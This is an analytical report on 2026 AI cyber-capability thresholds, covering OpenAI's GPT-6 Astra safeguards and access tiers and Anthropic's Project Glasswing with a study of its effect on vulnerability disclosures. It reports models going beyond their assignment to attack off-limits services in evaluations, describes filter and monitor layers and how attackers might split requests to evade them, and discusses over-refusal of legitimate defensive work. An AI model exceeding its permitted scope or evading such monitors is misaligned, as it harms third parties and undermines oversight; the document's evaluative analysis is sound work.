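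This doesn't make discovery a trigger, because signatories write their own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable, refer to what a model can do, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. A company could base its tiers entirely on completed attacks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) does roughly that. In its sample text for cyber offense, the threshold is a model that succeeds half the time on offensive challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Customers would then have to prove their identity before using the model's advanced offensive abilities. METR offers this as an illustration, not as its idea of a good framework.

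The requirement that tiers be measurable may matter more than the mention of discovery. Many of the thresholds above depend on words like "meaningful" or "material," which seem hard to measure without an agreed test and score.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It covers cyberattacks if the model carries them out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision." If a criminal used a model to find a flaw in hospital software and then ran the attack himself, the attack wouldn't fit this part of the definition, however many people died. The companies' own frameworks are mostly concerned with this kind of help to a human attacker.

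New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model that, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill did not name vulnerability discovery, and later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed legislation that would require the largest developers to test for four categories of risk, including offensive cyber operations, and to answer to a government agency with power to act on the results (Anthropic, 2026).

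California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with their thresholds for catastrophic risk and to comply with it. If a developer's framework included a commitment to restrict any model that finds zero-days, California could enforce it, even though the law doesn't require that commitment. Anthropic has published a separate document to comply with SB 53, which covers cyber offense and sorts models' abilities into tiers.

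## How much defensive work was blocked when a model crossed the threshold?

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, the highest level of cyber ability in its framework, and published how often the model completed several kinds of security work with its normal safeguards on. Users without special access could get almost no help with proof-of-concept exploits, but they could get little more help from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had reached only the High level. Ordinary bug finding probably stayed available, though not on a large scale.

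### Four weeks from warning to release

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring Astra wherever the model ran as an agent. Outside defenders lost nothing at this stage because they didn't have the model.

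OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links a two-week pause in some of the company's training to a different cause, the July break-in at Hugging Face, which didn't involve Astra.

OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it released the model two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations in Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted access program, would get it first, and that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would follow "in the coming days." OpenAI had warned that the safeguards would cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and could interrupt legitimate security work.

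OpenAI released a specialized version, GPT-6 Cyber, on November 5. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company at first limited it to a few approved customers because attackers could use it to make cyberattacks much worse.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What outside defenders gained |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Could not rule out Critical for Astra | Nothing |
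| August 10 | Divided Daybreak into two tiers, Blue and Red | GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer filters, or the new GPT-5.6-Cyber, after vetting |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical | Nothing |
| September 3 | Released Astra | Astra with full safeguards for most users, and with fewer for a small group of testers |
| November 5 | Released GPT-6 Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber for selected Red customers |

### How strong was the evidence for the rating?

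To reach the Critical level, a model has to build working zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, without human help. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is not strong evidence that it has reached this level, because the flaws in that test are public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given. It then recalled a different V8 flaw, made public in 2024, and used that one to take control.

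OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found two zero-days that nobody had planted, and it used them in its attacks.

The most direct evidence came from long attempts on real software. OpenAI's security experts watched for safety but could not give Astra any ideas. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser, but the experts noticed that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also found a way to get from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

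Irregular, an outside security lab, got a more mixed result. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "Elite." Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. When Astra took over a browser's JavaScript engine, for example, the lab had switched off the sandbox that would normally contain such an attack.

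These findings don't necessarily conflict. Irregular worked without public internet access, while Astra could search the web in OpenAI's tests, and Irregular and OpenAI may have meant different things by "hardened." Still, the threshold requires *many* hardened systems, and OpenAI describes only two successes of this kind in any detail. The rating was reasonable but cautious, and another company could have seen the same results and waited to assign it.

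Most of this evidence concerns exploitation. Astra had to find flaws to attack the browser and the operating system, but OpenAI did not rate it Critical for finding them. OpenAI's safeguards nevertheless restrict some kinds of discovery.

### What happens to a request

Suppose the volunteer who maintains the photo viewer asks Astra for a photo that exploits the missing length check. Several layers of safeguards could stop the request.

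OpenAI trained Astra itself to refuse some requests. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick models into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

If Astra starts to answer, a separate, fast classifier checks whether the conversation is about cybersecurity. If it is, a slower model reads the answer, compares it with a list of threats, and blocks it if the risk is too high. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors patterns of activity inside Astra as it writes. If these patterns suggest that something harmful is coming, the system holds back the text until another check finishes.

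OpenAI also looks at what an account does over time. If the activity seems suspicious, OpenAI may move the account to a stricter setting, in which Astra refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defense. It may also ban the user or suggest that they apply for trusted access. OpenAI calls this "a coarse tool" and accepts that it will flag some valuable defensive work.

Another monitor checks whether Astra is exceeding its instructions, regardless of the user's intent. It can also stop legitimate work, and it may be especially disruptive for bug hunters, who often leave agents running for hours. ChatGPT users can sometimes review the problem and resume, but developers whose programs call Astra directly may have to start again.

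OpenAI's clearest restriction on finding flaws blocks "scaled agentic vulnerability research" by anyone outside the trusted access program. In describing the rule, OpenAI doesn't say how many files, agents or hours count as "scaled." A hundred agents reading every file in FFmpeg would probably count, as would a search like OpenAI's own run on the Linux kernel, but a question about the photo viewer's caption function surely wouldn't. OpenAI also blocks users outside the program from developing exploits that chain several flaws together.

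OpenAI looks at scale because it worries that an attacker could combine permissible steps into a harmful operation by spreading them over several conversations or accounts. A large search is also more likely to find a serious flaw in software that millions of people use, but defenders need large searches for the same reason. Anthropic's researchers used one to find the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw. Under OpenAI's rule, a volunteer could check a function they already suspect but might not be able to search the rest of the code.

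### What Daybreak Blue and Red allow

Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model. Blue is meant for reviewing code, checking patches, finding flaws, analyzing malware and responding to break-ins. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with it.

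Daybreak Red adds OpenAI's specialized security models, of which GPT-5.6-Cyber was the newest in August.

Both tiers are open to individuals and organizations. Applicants have to prove who they are, accept limits on use and monitoring, and make legal declarations about their work. Since September 1, individuals have also needed a hardware security key, a device that protects an account if someone steals its password. OpenAI is taking steps to keep out high-risk organizations and people in high-risk places, which will presumably also exclude some honest maintainers.

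OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a program that brings its cyber models into security companies' products and services, so some defenders can benefit without joining. The program's members include Cisco and CrowdStrike. OpenAI also offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak* page. The credits help projects that can't afford the model, but they don't solve the problem of getting approved.

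The tiers existed before Astra, but not every Blue member got a less restricted version of the model as soon as it was released. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work, with wider access through Blue to follow. On November 5, two months after the release, OpenAI was still extending early access through Blue to more organizations and individual researchers.

### The completion rates

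OpenAI tested both models on tasks meant to show whether the safeguards interfere with useful defensive work. Red-teaming here means attacking a system with its owner's permission.

| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol, default | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, default | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, analysis and patching | Below 100% | 100% | Below 100% | 100% |
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
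| Red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The Blue column roughly shows what each model will do without the default restrictions. Astra completed 92% of the exploit tasks under Blue and 2.4% by default, so the default safeguards blocked about 97% of the work it would otherwise have done. For red-teaming, they blocked about 90%.

The safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, a High model, already denied users without special access nearly all of this help. They blocked about 94% of the exploit tasks and 88% of the red-teaming tasks that the model completed under Blue. Moving from a High model to a Critical one therefore raised the blocked share by only two or three percentage points.

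If a threshold caused the loss, it was mainly the High threshold. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and has strengthened its filters with each release since. A defender who switches from Astra to the cheaper GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna probably won't be blocked much less often, because OpenAI rates both models High and gives them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors.

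The Critical rating also delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks, so every defender had to wait for a better bug finder. It made OpenAI more careful about giving Blue members a less restricted Astra, too. The completion rates don't measure either effect.

#### Was discovery itself restricted?

The default completion rate for discovery, analysis and patching would show most directly whether the safeguards restrict bug finding. OpenAI writes that Blue "raises" completion to 100% for both models, which implies a lower default rate, but its discussion of the results doesn't say how much lower. If the default rate were 95%, the photo viewer's volunteer would hardly notice the safeguards, but at 40% they would soon look for another model.

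Some evidence suggests that the default rate was fairly high. The block on discovery that OpenAI describes applies to large-scale research. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* reports that the widely released Astra will review code for security problems and write patches, but will refuse to create proof-of-concept exploits. A model that reviews code well is still useful for finding bugs.

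It is harder to tell what happens to work that falls between suspecting a flaw and exploiting it. OpenAI's phrase "proof-of-concept exploit" could refer to a photo that only crashes the viewer or to one that takes control of it. The company says these tasks help defenders judge whether a flaw can be exploited, which suggests that they go beyond causing a crash. If the category includes crashing inputs, defenders lose more, because maintainers rely on such inputs to confirm flaws and check patches.

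OpenAI also chose the tasks and doesn't say how often real defenders ask for each kind. A 97% loss on exploit tasks could affect a small part of all defensive work if most people only want their code checked, but it would affect much of the work of a company that tests other companies' security.

### Many advanced requests should be refused

A more dramatic set of numbers came out in August. OpenAI wrote a collection of advanced security requests, such as getting around a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine, and measured how often each model would answer:

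| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

At least one of the requests OpenAI published would help attackers as well as defenders, so it would be a mistake to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol blocked 98.5% of advanced defense. The request asks for a complete Mac program that avoids the system's password prompts and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. Anyone with those cookies may be able to use the victim's accounts without a password. A company might want such a program to test whether its staff would notice a thief, but a thief could use it unchanged. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered the request, and the other three configurations refused.

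OpenAI wants its general models to refuse many of these requests, even for Blue members. Astra completed 3.5% of them under Blue, and OpenAI presents that as evidence that the safeguards still work. Some of the refused requests would have helped defenders, but we can't tell how many from the completion rate. The exploit and red-teaming results are better evidence of how much useful defensive work was blocked, because OpenAI chose those tasks to represent it.

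Blue, which removes the outer filters and leaves the model's own training in place, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion of proof-of-concept exploits from 5% to 90% but barely affected the advanced requests. The filters must therefore have been the main barrier to ordinary exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol itself refuses the advanced requests, so OpenAI had to train a different model to answer them.

GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is not always more capable. It did better at turning known flaws into exploits on ExploitGym, but worse on ExploitBench's standard setting. It also did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. A defender who moves from Blue to Red may gain more from fewer refusals than from any extra ability.

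### What defenders say about refusals

Less evidence comes from defenders themselves. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many had been getting high refusal rates from leading AI models. It didn't name any of them or give figures.

OpenAI acknowledges that security researchers encountered "persistent refusals" from GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model built for security work. These researchers had already passed OpenAI's checks, and that approval reduced the refusals but did not eliminate them.

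Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said that fewer unnecessary refusals help authorized researchers "preserve momentum." He also said that in under a day, GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose these comments for its launch announcement, so they are not a neutral sample, and the faster work could be due to a better model as well as fewer refusals.

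An agent may spend hours forming and testing guesses about a large program, and one refusal near the end can waste all of that effort. In a completion rate, this counts as one failed task, the same as a question the model declined in the first second.

These accounts all predate Astra's release. They make it plausible that defenders lost a lot of time to refusals, but they can't show whether Astra made the problem better or worse.

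### A hypothetical filter

Filters have the same problem with false alarms as XBOW. If few of the model's users are criminals, even a fairly accurate filter will block mostly honest people. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose 99,900 defenders and 100 criminals each ask a model for a proof-of-concept exploit. A filter that judges each request on its own blocks 95% of the criminals' requests and mistakenly blocks 5% of the defenders'. It would stop 95 criminals and 4,995 defenders, so about 98% of the people it blocks would be defenders. Even if it mistakenly blocked only 1% of the defenders' requests, it would stop 999 defenders, more than ten for every criminal it stops.

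Even the 5% error rate may be too optimistic, because defenders and criminals can send identical requests. Astra completed 2.4% of exploit tasks by default. A filter that let through the same share of requests and couldn't tell the two groups apart would stop about 98 criminals and 97,500 defenders.

The filter may still be justified despite that ratio. OpenAI worries about disasters such as an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, or a break-in at financial institutions that costs billions of dollars. Preventing one of these could be worth a great deal of inconvenience to honest users. The case for the filter is weaker if criminals can use another model or divide their work into requests that each look harmless.

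Checking an account's history gives the filter more evidence than a single message does, and it helps with requests split into parts. It doesn't help much with newcomers, because a student looking for their first bug and a criminal with a new account both have no history.

Vetting works differently, because it separates out a group with far fewer criminals in it. How much defensive work this saves depends on how many defenders get in. Let *v* be the share of defensive exploit tasks that come from people with Blue access. If those people get Astra's Blue completion rate and everyone else gets the default, then:

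share of tasks completed = 0.92 × *v* + 0.024 × (1 − *v*)

| Share of tasks from people with Blue access | Share of all tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 11.4% |
| 50% | 47.2% |
| 90% | 83.0% |

If only a tenth of the tasks come from people with access, raising Blue's completion rate from 92% to 100% would raise the total only from 11.4% to 12.2%. Giving more defenders access would raise it much more. OpenAI's tests can't measure *v*, the share of tasks that come from people with access, and without it nobody can use the published completion rates to calculate how much defensive work was lost. For Astra, *v* was probably very low in early September, when only a small group of testers had permission for advanced work.

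### Wider access in November

A model's rating evidently doesn't determine what it refuses. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to find flaws and show that they are exploitable, although it has the same Critical rating as Astra. GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol are both rated High, but GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of the advanced requests and Sol answered 1.5%.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Cyber would stay within its assignment by giving it a hard task alongside other services that were easy to break into but off limits (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*). The model went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and never did so when it also had safety instructions. This makes an honest researcher's agent less likely to attack a stranger's computer, but it doesn't prevent a dishonest researcher from misusing the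 model.

The model has already helped defenders. An early search of Firefox found 81 unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, and Mozilla has since released fixes for many of them. Riley also reports that Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber and Astra broadly comparable, except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber did better. A researcher with a less restricted Astra may therefore lose little by not having GPT-6 Cyber.

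OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6 Cyber to all Red customers over the following weeks and to create a separate Red group for companies that defend critical infrastructure. It was also opening GPT-5.6-Cyber, previously limited to some Red customers, to all of them. By default, programs can call GPT-6 Cyber only from an approved network, which is easier for a security company to arrange than for a volunteer working alone.

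## Did early access for selected defenders make software safer?

OpenAI sold Astra widely and relied on filters to stop customers from using it in attacks. Five months earlier, Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview off the market and given it to selected organizations so that they could fix their software first. The largest of these organizations have since published far more vulnerabilities, and the model probably accounts for much of the increase. Attackers don't yet seem to be exploiting fewer flaws in those companies' products.

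### From fifty organizations to three tiers

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, giving selected defenders early access to its Mythos Preview model. The model could turn software flaws into working attacks far more often than earlier models, and Anthropic had no safeguards that it trusted to block the most dangerous answers. The company also expected other developers to have similar models soon. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) presents early access as a way to let defenders use the model before attackers have anything comparable.

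The twelve launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, but Anthropic didn't name them. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

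On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these organizations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic still had no formal program for deciding who else could use its least restricted models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview.

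In August, business customers began scanning their own code with the model's successor, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't send the model instructions. This gives them much less chance to steer the model toward an attack.

On October 6 Anthropic combined Glasswing with its existing program for vetted security workers. Defenders now apply for one of three tiers, and Glasswing's members move to the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules:

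| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Analyzing malware, responding to break-ins, checking whether reported flaws are real | Also penetration testing and writing exploits | Also high-risk testing of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
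| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None, and the US government takes part in the review |

The biggest step is from the first tier, Defense Access, to the second, Red Team Access. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that in a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench, the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for users with Defense Access, and none for users with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards.

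### What does "verified" mean, and how many flaws were fixed?

When it announced the tiers, Anthropic said Glasswing had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. It said Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 through October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were rated high or critical.

The meaning of "verified" is fairly clear for the open-source flaws. Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces each flaw, reassesses its severity and checks whether a fix already exists. The May 22 update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives early results for 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. The 5,500 figure is close to the 6,009 confirmed findings on Anthropic's public dashboard in early November, so the two probably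 use the same standard.

The 129,000 figure is harder to interpret because it comes from a survey of only some of the partners, and The Hacker News doesn't define "verified" or report how many flaws were fixed. Each partner may have used its own standard. Anthropic expects the "true impact" to be at least five times higher. Five times the 33,000 serious flaws would be 165,000, more than all the verified flaws of any severity in the announcement. Most of that estimate therefore depends on partners the survey didn't cover.

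Nobody outside the program knows how many of the 129,000 flaws the partners have fixed. Only the open-source part has public records, and these show few fixes. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger from November 2, compared with the 629 patches that Anthropic knew of. The count may be lower because Anthropic had made only about a fifth of its findings public.

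Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's dashboard and found the criticism partly justified and partly a misreading. He also notes that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own software and quietly patch. The low number of open-source fixes is therefore weak evidence about the partners' own products. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected in June that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it, which is still a fair complaint about the 129,000 figure.

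### Mosk's comparison with Chinese firms

Published vulnerabilities are easier to check because their CVE records are public. Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, collected all 176,384 records published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 entries that appear only in China's national database. He assigned each flaw to the company whose product contained it, so a bug that a Google researcher finds in an Apple phone counts toward Apple's total.

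Mosk's study, released in November 2026, covers 13 selected firms: the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. A simple before-and-after comparison of these firms would be misleading, because AI tools were improving for everyone. He therefore compared them with 267 Chinese firms, such as Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic has barred companies under Chinese ownership from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could join. The comparison covers six months on each side of the launch, and its basic equation is:

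log(1 + *N*) = firm's usual level + general level that month + *β* × access

Here *N* is the number of vulnerabilities published in a firm's products in a given month. "Access" is 1 for a selected firm from the month it joined and 0 otherwise. The equation uses a logarithm to compare proportional growth, because a selected firm usually publishes far more flaws than a Chinese one. Mosk estimated *β* at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, the selected firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms'. The selected firms had averaged 29 flaws a month each before the launch, so the increase was about 36 a month per firm.

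The increase wasn't limited to minor bugs or to the kinds that AI finds most easily:

| Type of vulnerability | Increase relative to Chinese firms |
|---|---|
| All | 120% |
| High-impact (above-average potential damage) | 150% |
| Usable over a network without an account | 110% |
| Hard to confirm automatically, such as a missing permission check | 105% |
| Memory-safety | 90% |

Mosk also considered whether the firms were just publishing old reports. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that most of the flaws were new discoveries. When he set the launch date a year earlier in his analysis, he found no effect. Disclosures began to rise in March 2026, but the partners were already using the model by then.

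China regulates disclosure, so the comparison would exaggerate the effect if Chinese authorities had started holding back more flaws in April. Mosk found no sign of this. After the launch, Chinese vendors published about 62 of their own flaws a month, up from 46. He also tried adding Russian firms, which Anthropic bars too, but few of them publish CVE records. Nine Russian firms contributed only ten vulnerabilities, so the comparison is mainly with China.

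### How much of the increase came from Mythos Preview?

Anthropic didn't choose the firms at random. They are all American and include some of the world's largest software makers, which had other ways to find more bugs in 2026. Google is the clearest example, because its own Big Sleep and Gemini were already finding flaws in Chrome. The number of vulnerabilities published in Google's products rose from an average of 70 a month before the launch to 671 between June and September. Even without Google, the other selected firms' disclosures doubled relative to the Chinese firms'. But leaving out one company at a time doesn't separate the effect of early access from the effect of the firms' own tools if several of them had good ones.

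Unlike the Chinese firms, the selected firms could also use Anthropic's public models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate change from that month, the increase linked to Mythos Preview fell from 120% to about 63%, and the February change was about 57%. This split is rough because the February change also includes March, when the partners already had Mythos Preview. Still, some of the apparent benefit of selection may have come from models that most companies outside China could buy.

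The records of who found each flaw also allow other explanations. The firms' own security teams went from about 4 published findings a month per firm to 32. Those teams had Mythos Preview, so this increase is the best evidence that the model helped. But findings credited to outsiders rose by more in absolute terms, from 18 to 54. Some of these outsiders worked for other Glasswing members, but independent researchers didn't have the model. Many of the outsiders were newcomers, whose findings may have been part of the wave of AI-assisted reports that HackerOne saw from February.

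#### A check against Western companies

Mosk also compared the selected firms with 26 large non-Chinese companies, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. The estimated increase was about 40% (*β* = 0.339), and the evidence for it was weaker. This comparison stops at the end of May because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing in June. The difference between the selected firms and the Chinese firms was smaller in the first two months and grew later, so the shorter period may explain much of the gap between the 40% and 120% estimates.

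At least one of the 26 companies in Mosk's comparison group seems to have had the model all along. The group includes Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that Anthropic cited in May as an example of what partners had achieved. Others could be among the 40 or so organizations that Anthropic didn't name. If the model led these companies to publish more flaws, the 40% estimate is too low.

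Cloudflare also shows that a company's disclosures can be a poor measure of the flaws it finds. It had found 2,000 bugs by late May, 400 of them high or critical, but Mosk's data show no published vulnerabilities in its products for April or May. A company that runs software on its own servers can often fix a flaw without telling the public, since customers have nothing to install. The 13 selected firms published roughly 8,900 vulnerabilities, found by any method, between April and September, while the larger group of Glasswing partners verified at least 129,000 between April and July.

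#### The comparison is with other AI tools

The Chinese firms also had access to AI models such as DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, which the UK's AI Security Institute judged to be four to seven months behind American models on security tasks. Mosk's estimates therefore describe the advantage of Mythos Preview over those models. AI's overall effect on bug finding is probably larger.

His study also can't show whether Anthropic was right to restrict the model. That would require knowing what would have happened if everyone had received it in April. More defenders, including the maintainers and researchers Anthropic left out, would have found flaws, but attackers would have had the model too. The results do show that the selected firms benefited.

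### Did fixes keep up, and did attacks fall?

Finding twice as many flaws won't help much if engineers can't fix them. Mosk measured repair speed using Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which reports outside researchers' findings to software vendors and records when they release fixes. Relative to other vendors, the selected firms took no longer to release fixes than before, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The median delay for Linux distributions, which package fixes and pass them on to users, stayed at one day.

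Both measures cover only flaws that became public. The partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws by late May, while Mosk's main estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. Some of the undisclosed flaws may have been in private systems, but many may have been waiting for a fix. Mosk concludes that fixing flaws, rather than finding them, may become the main constraint. He also couldn't see whether users installed the fixes.

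Because publishing a flaw also informs attackers, Mosk used two public lists of known attacks to check how often attackers exploited the published vulnerabilities:

| Share of the selected firms' flaws exploited | Change relative to Chinese firms | Change relative to 26 large Western companies |
|---|---|---|
| Before or at publication | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |
| Within one month of publication | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | No clear change |
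| Within three months of publication | No clear change | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |

The one-month comparison with Chinese firms shows a fall of about two thirds in the share of published flaws that attackers exploited, but the number of exploited flaws didn't change measurably. Both before and after the launch, the selected firms published about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share can fall just because firms publish more flaws. If attackers exploit 6 of 400 published flaws, the share is 1.5%. If the firms then publish 1,200 flaws and attackers still exploit 6, the share falls to 0.5%, although nobody has prevented an attack.

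The numbers are also very small. In the main comparison window, attackers exploited eight flaws in Chinese products within three months of publication, against 59 in the selected firms' products. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also takes much longer to appear, with a median of 175 days after publication, so short windows miss many attacks. Mosk calls the falling share "suggestive rather than established." His counts rule out a doubling of attacks on the selected firms, but not a moderate rise or fall.

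The results give some reassurance about disclosure. There is no evidence that attackers used the extra flaws, even though these looked as dangerous as earlier ones on a standard system for predicting exploitation, and published exploit code increased about as fast as disclosures did, at least in the comparison with Western companies. VulnCheck similarly found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic by November 9. One was in Ghost, a website publishing system, and the other was in a file server from Rejetto.

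To show that early access prevented attacks, researchers would need to see a fall in zero-days used against the selected firms. Attackers use only about four a month against those firms, and they had probably prepared many of the ones they used in mid-2026 before the launch. A real benefit could therefore take more than six months to appear.

### Researchers and maintainers outside the program

Independent researchers lost their usual advantage in finding flaws in the selected firms' code, because the firms' own teams now had a much better tool. Mosk followed 7,237 independent researchers credited with finding at least one flaw published in 2024. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the selected firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, relative to those who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in other companies' code outside China, and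 were no more likely to stop reporting altogether.

The change was small for most individuals. Of these researchers, 981 had done more than half of their 2024 work on the selected firms' code, and each made about one fewer finding there every two years. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch. Newcomers more than made up for the decline, so the total number of outside reports tripled even as established specialists moved elsewhere.

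Their move may have spread some of the benefit to software that Mythos Preview hadn't reached. They may also have lost income, since large companies often pay well for reports, but Mosk didn't measure this. His results also can't show what these researchers would have found if they had used the model themselves.

Maintainers of small open-source projects could apply for access through another Anthropic program from the start, and large foundations received money and credits. But Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and sent their maintainers reports, so many volunteers received findings from a model they weren't using. Some asked the company to slow down. O'Shei (2026) sees the same problem with OpenAI's restricted model, arguing in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetting favors companies that can afford compliance work and leaves independent maintainers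 "on the receiving end of automated discovery tools."

Some evidence suggests that giving code owners a scanning tool works better than sending them vulnerability reports. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this was faster than open-source patching largely because the businesses were fixing their own code. These businesses also have paid engineers, so a volunteer with the same product might not do nearly as well.

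Anthropic has since made access easier for individuals. In August it set aside $35 million in credits for organizations that help open-source maintainers. Since October, the volunteer who maintains the photo viewer has been able to apply for Defense Access directly. They need a paid account and a government photo ID, and must let Anthropic retain their data. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

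With that access, the volunteer can check whether a reported crash is real. They can't get Red Team Access to write an exploit and find out how dangerous the crash is, because only organizations can apply. Bug bounty hunters who work alone can't get it either. Small testing firms can qualify without a recognized accreditation if they have at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and proof of recent client work.

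### Countries that can lose access

Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese and Russian companies is a private rule, but Mosk observes that it works like an export control. The case for it is fairly strong, because Chinese law has since 2021 required vendors to report vulnerabilities in their products to a government ministry within two days. A Chinese company using Mythos Preview would have had to keep telling the state about unpatched flaws, some of them perhaps in code that other companies also use.

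But leaving flaws in Chinese products can hurt people elsewhere. In Mosk's data, most of the exploited vulnerabilities in Chinese products are in routers and cameras, which attackers infect and combine into large networks that they can use against targets in any country. Denying the manufacturers a better bug finder leaves more of these devices open to attack.

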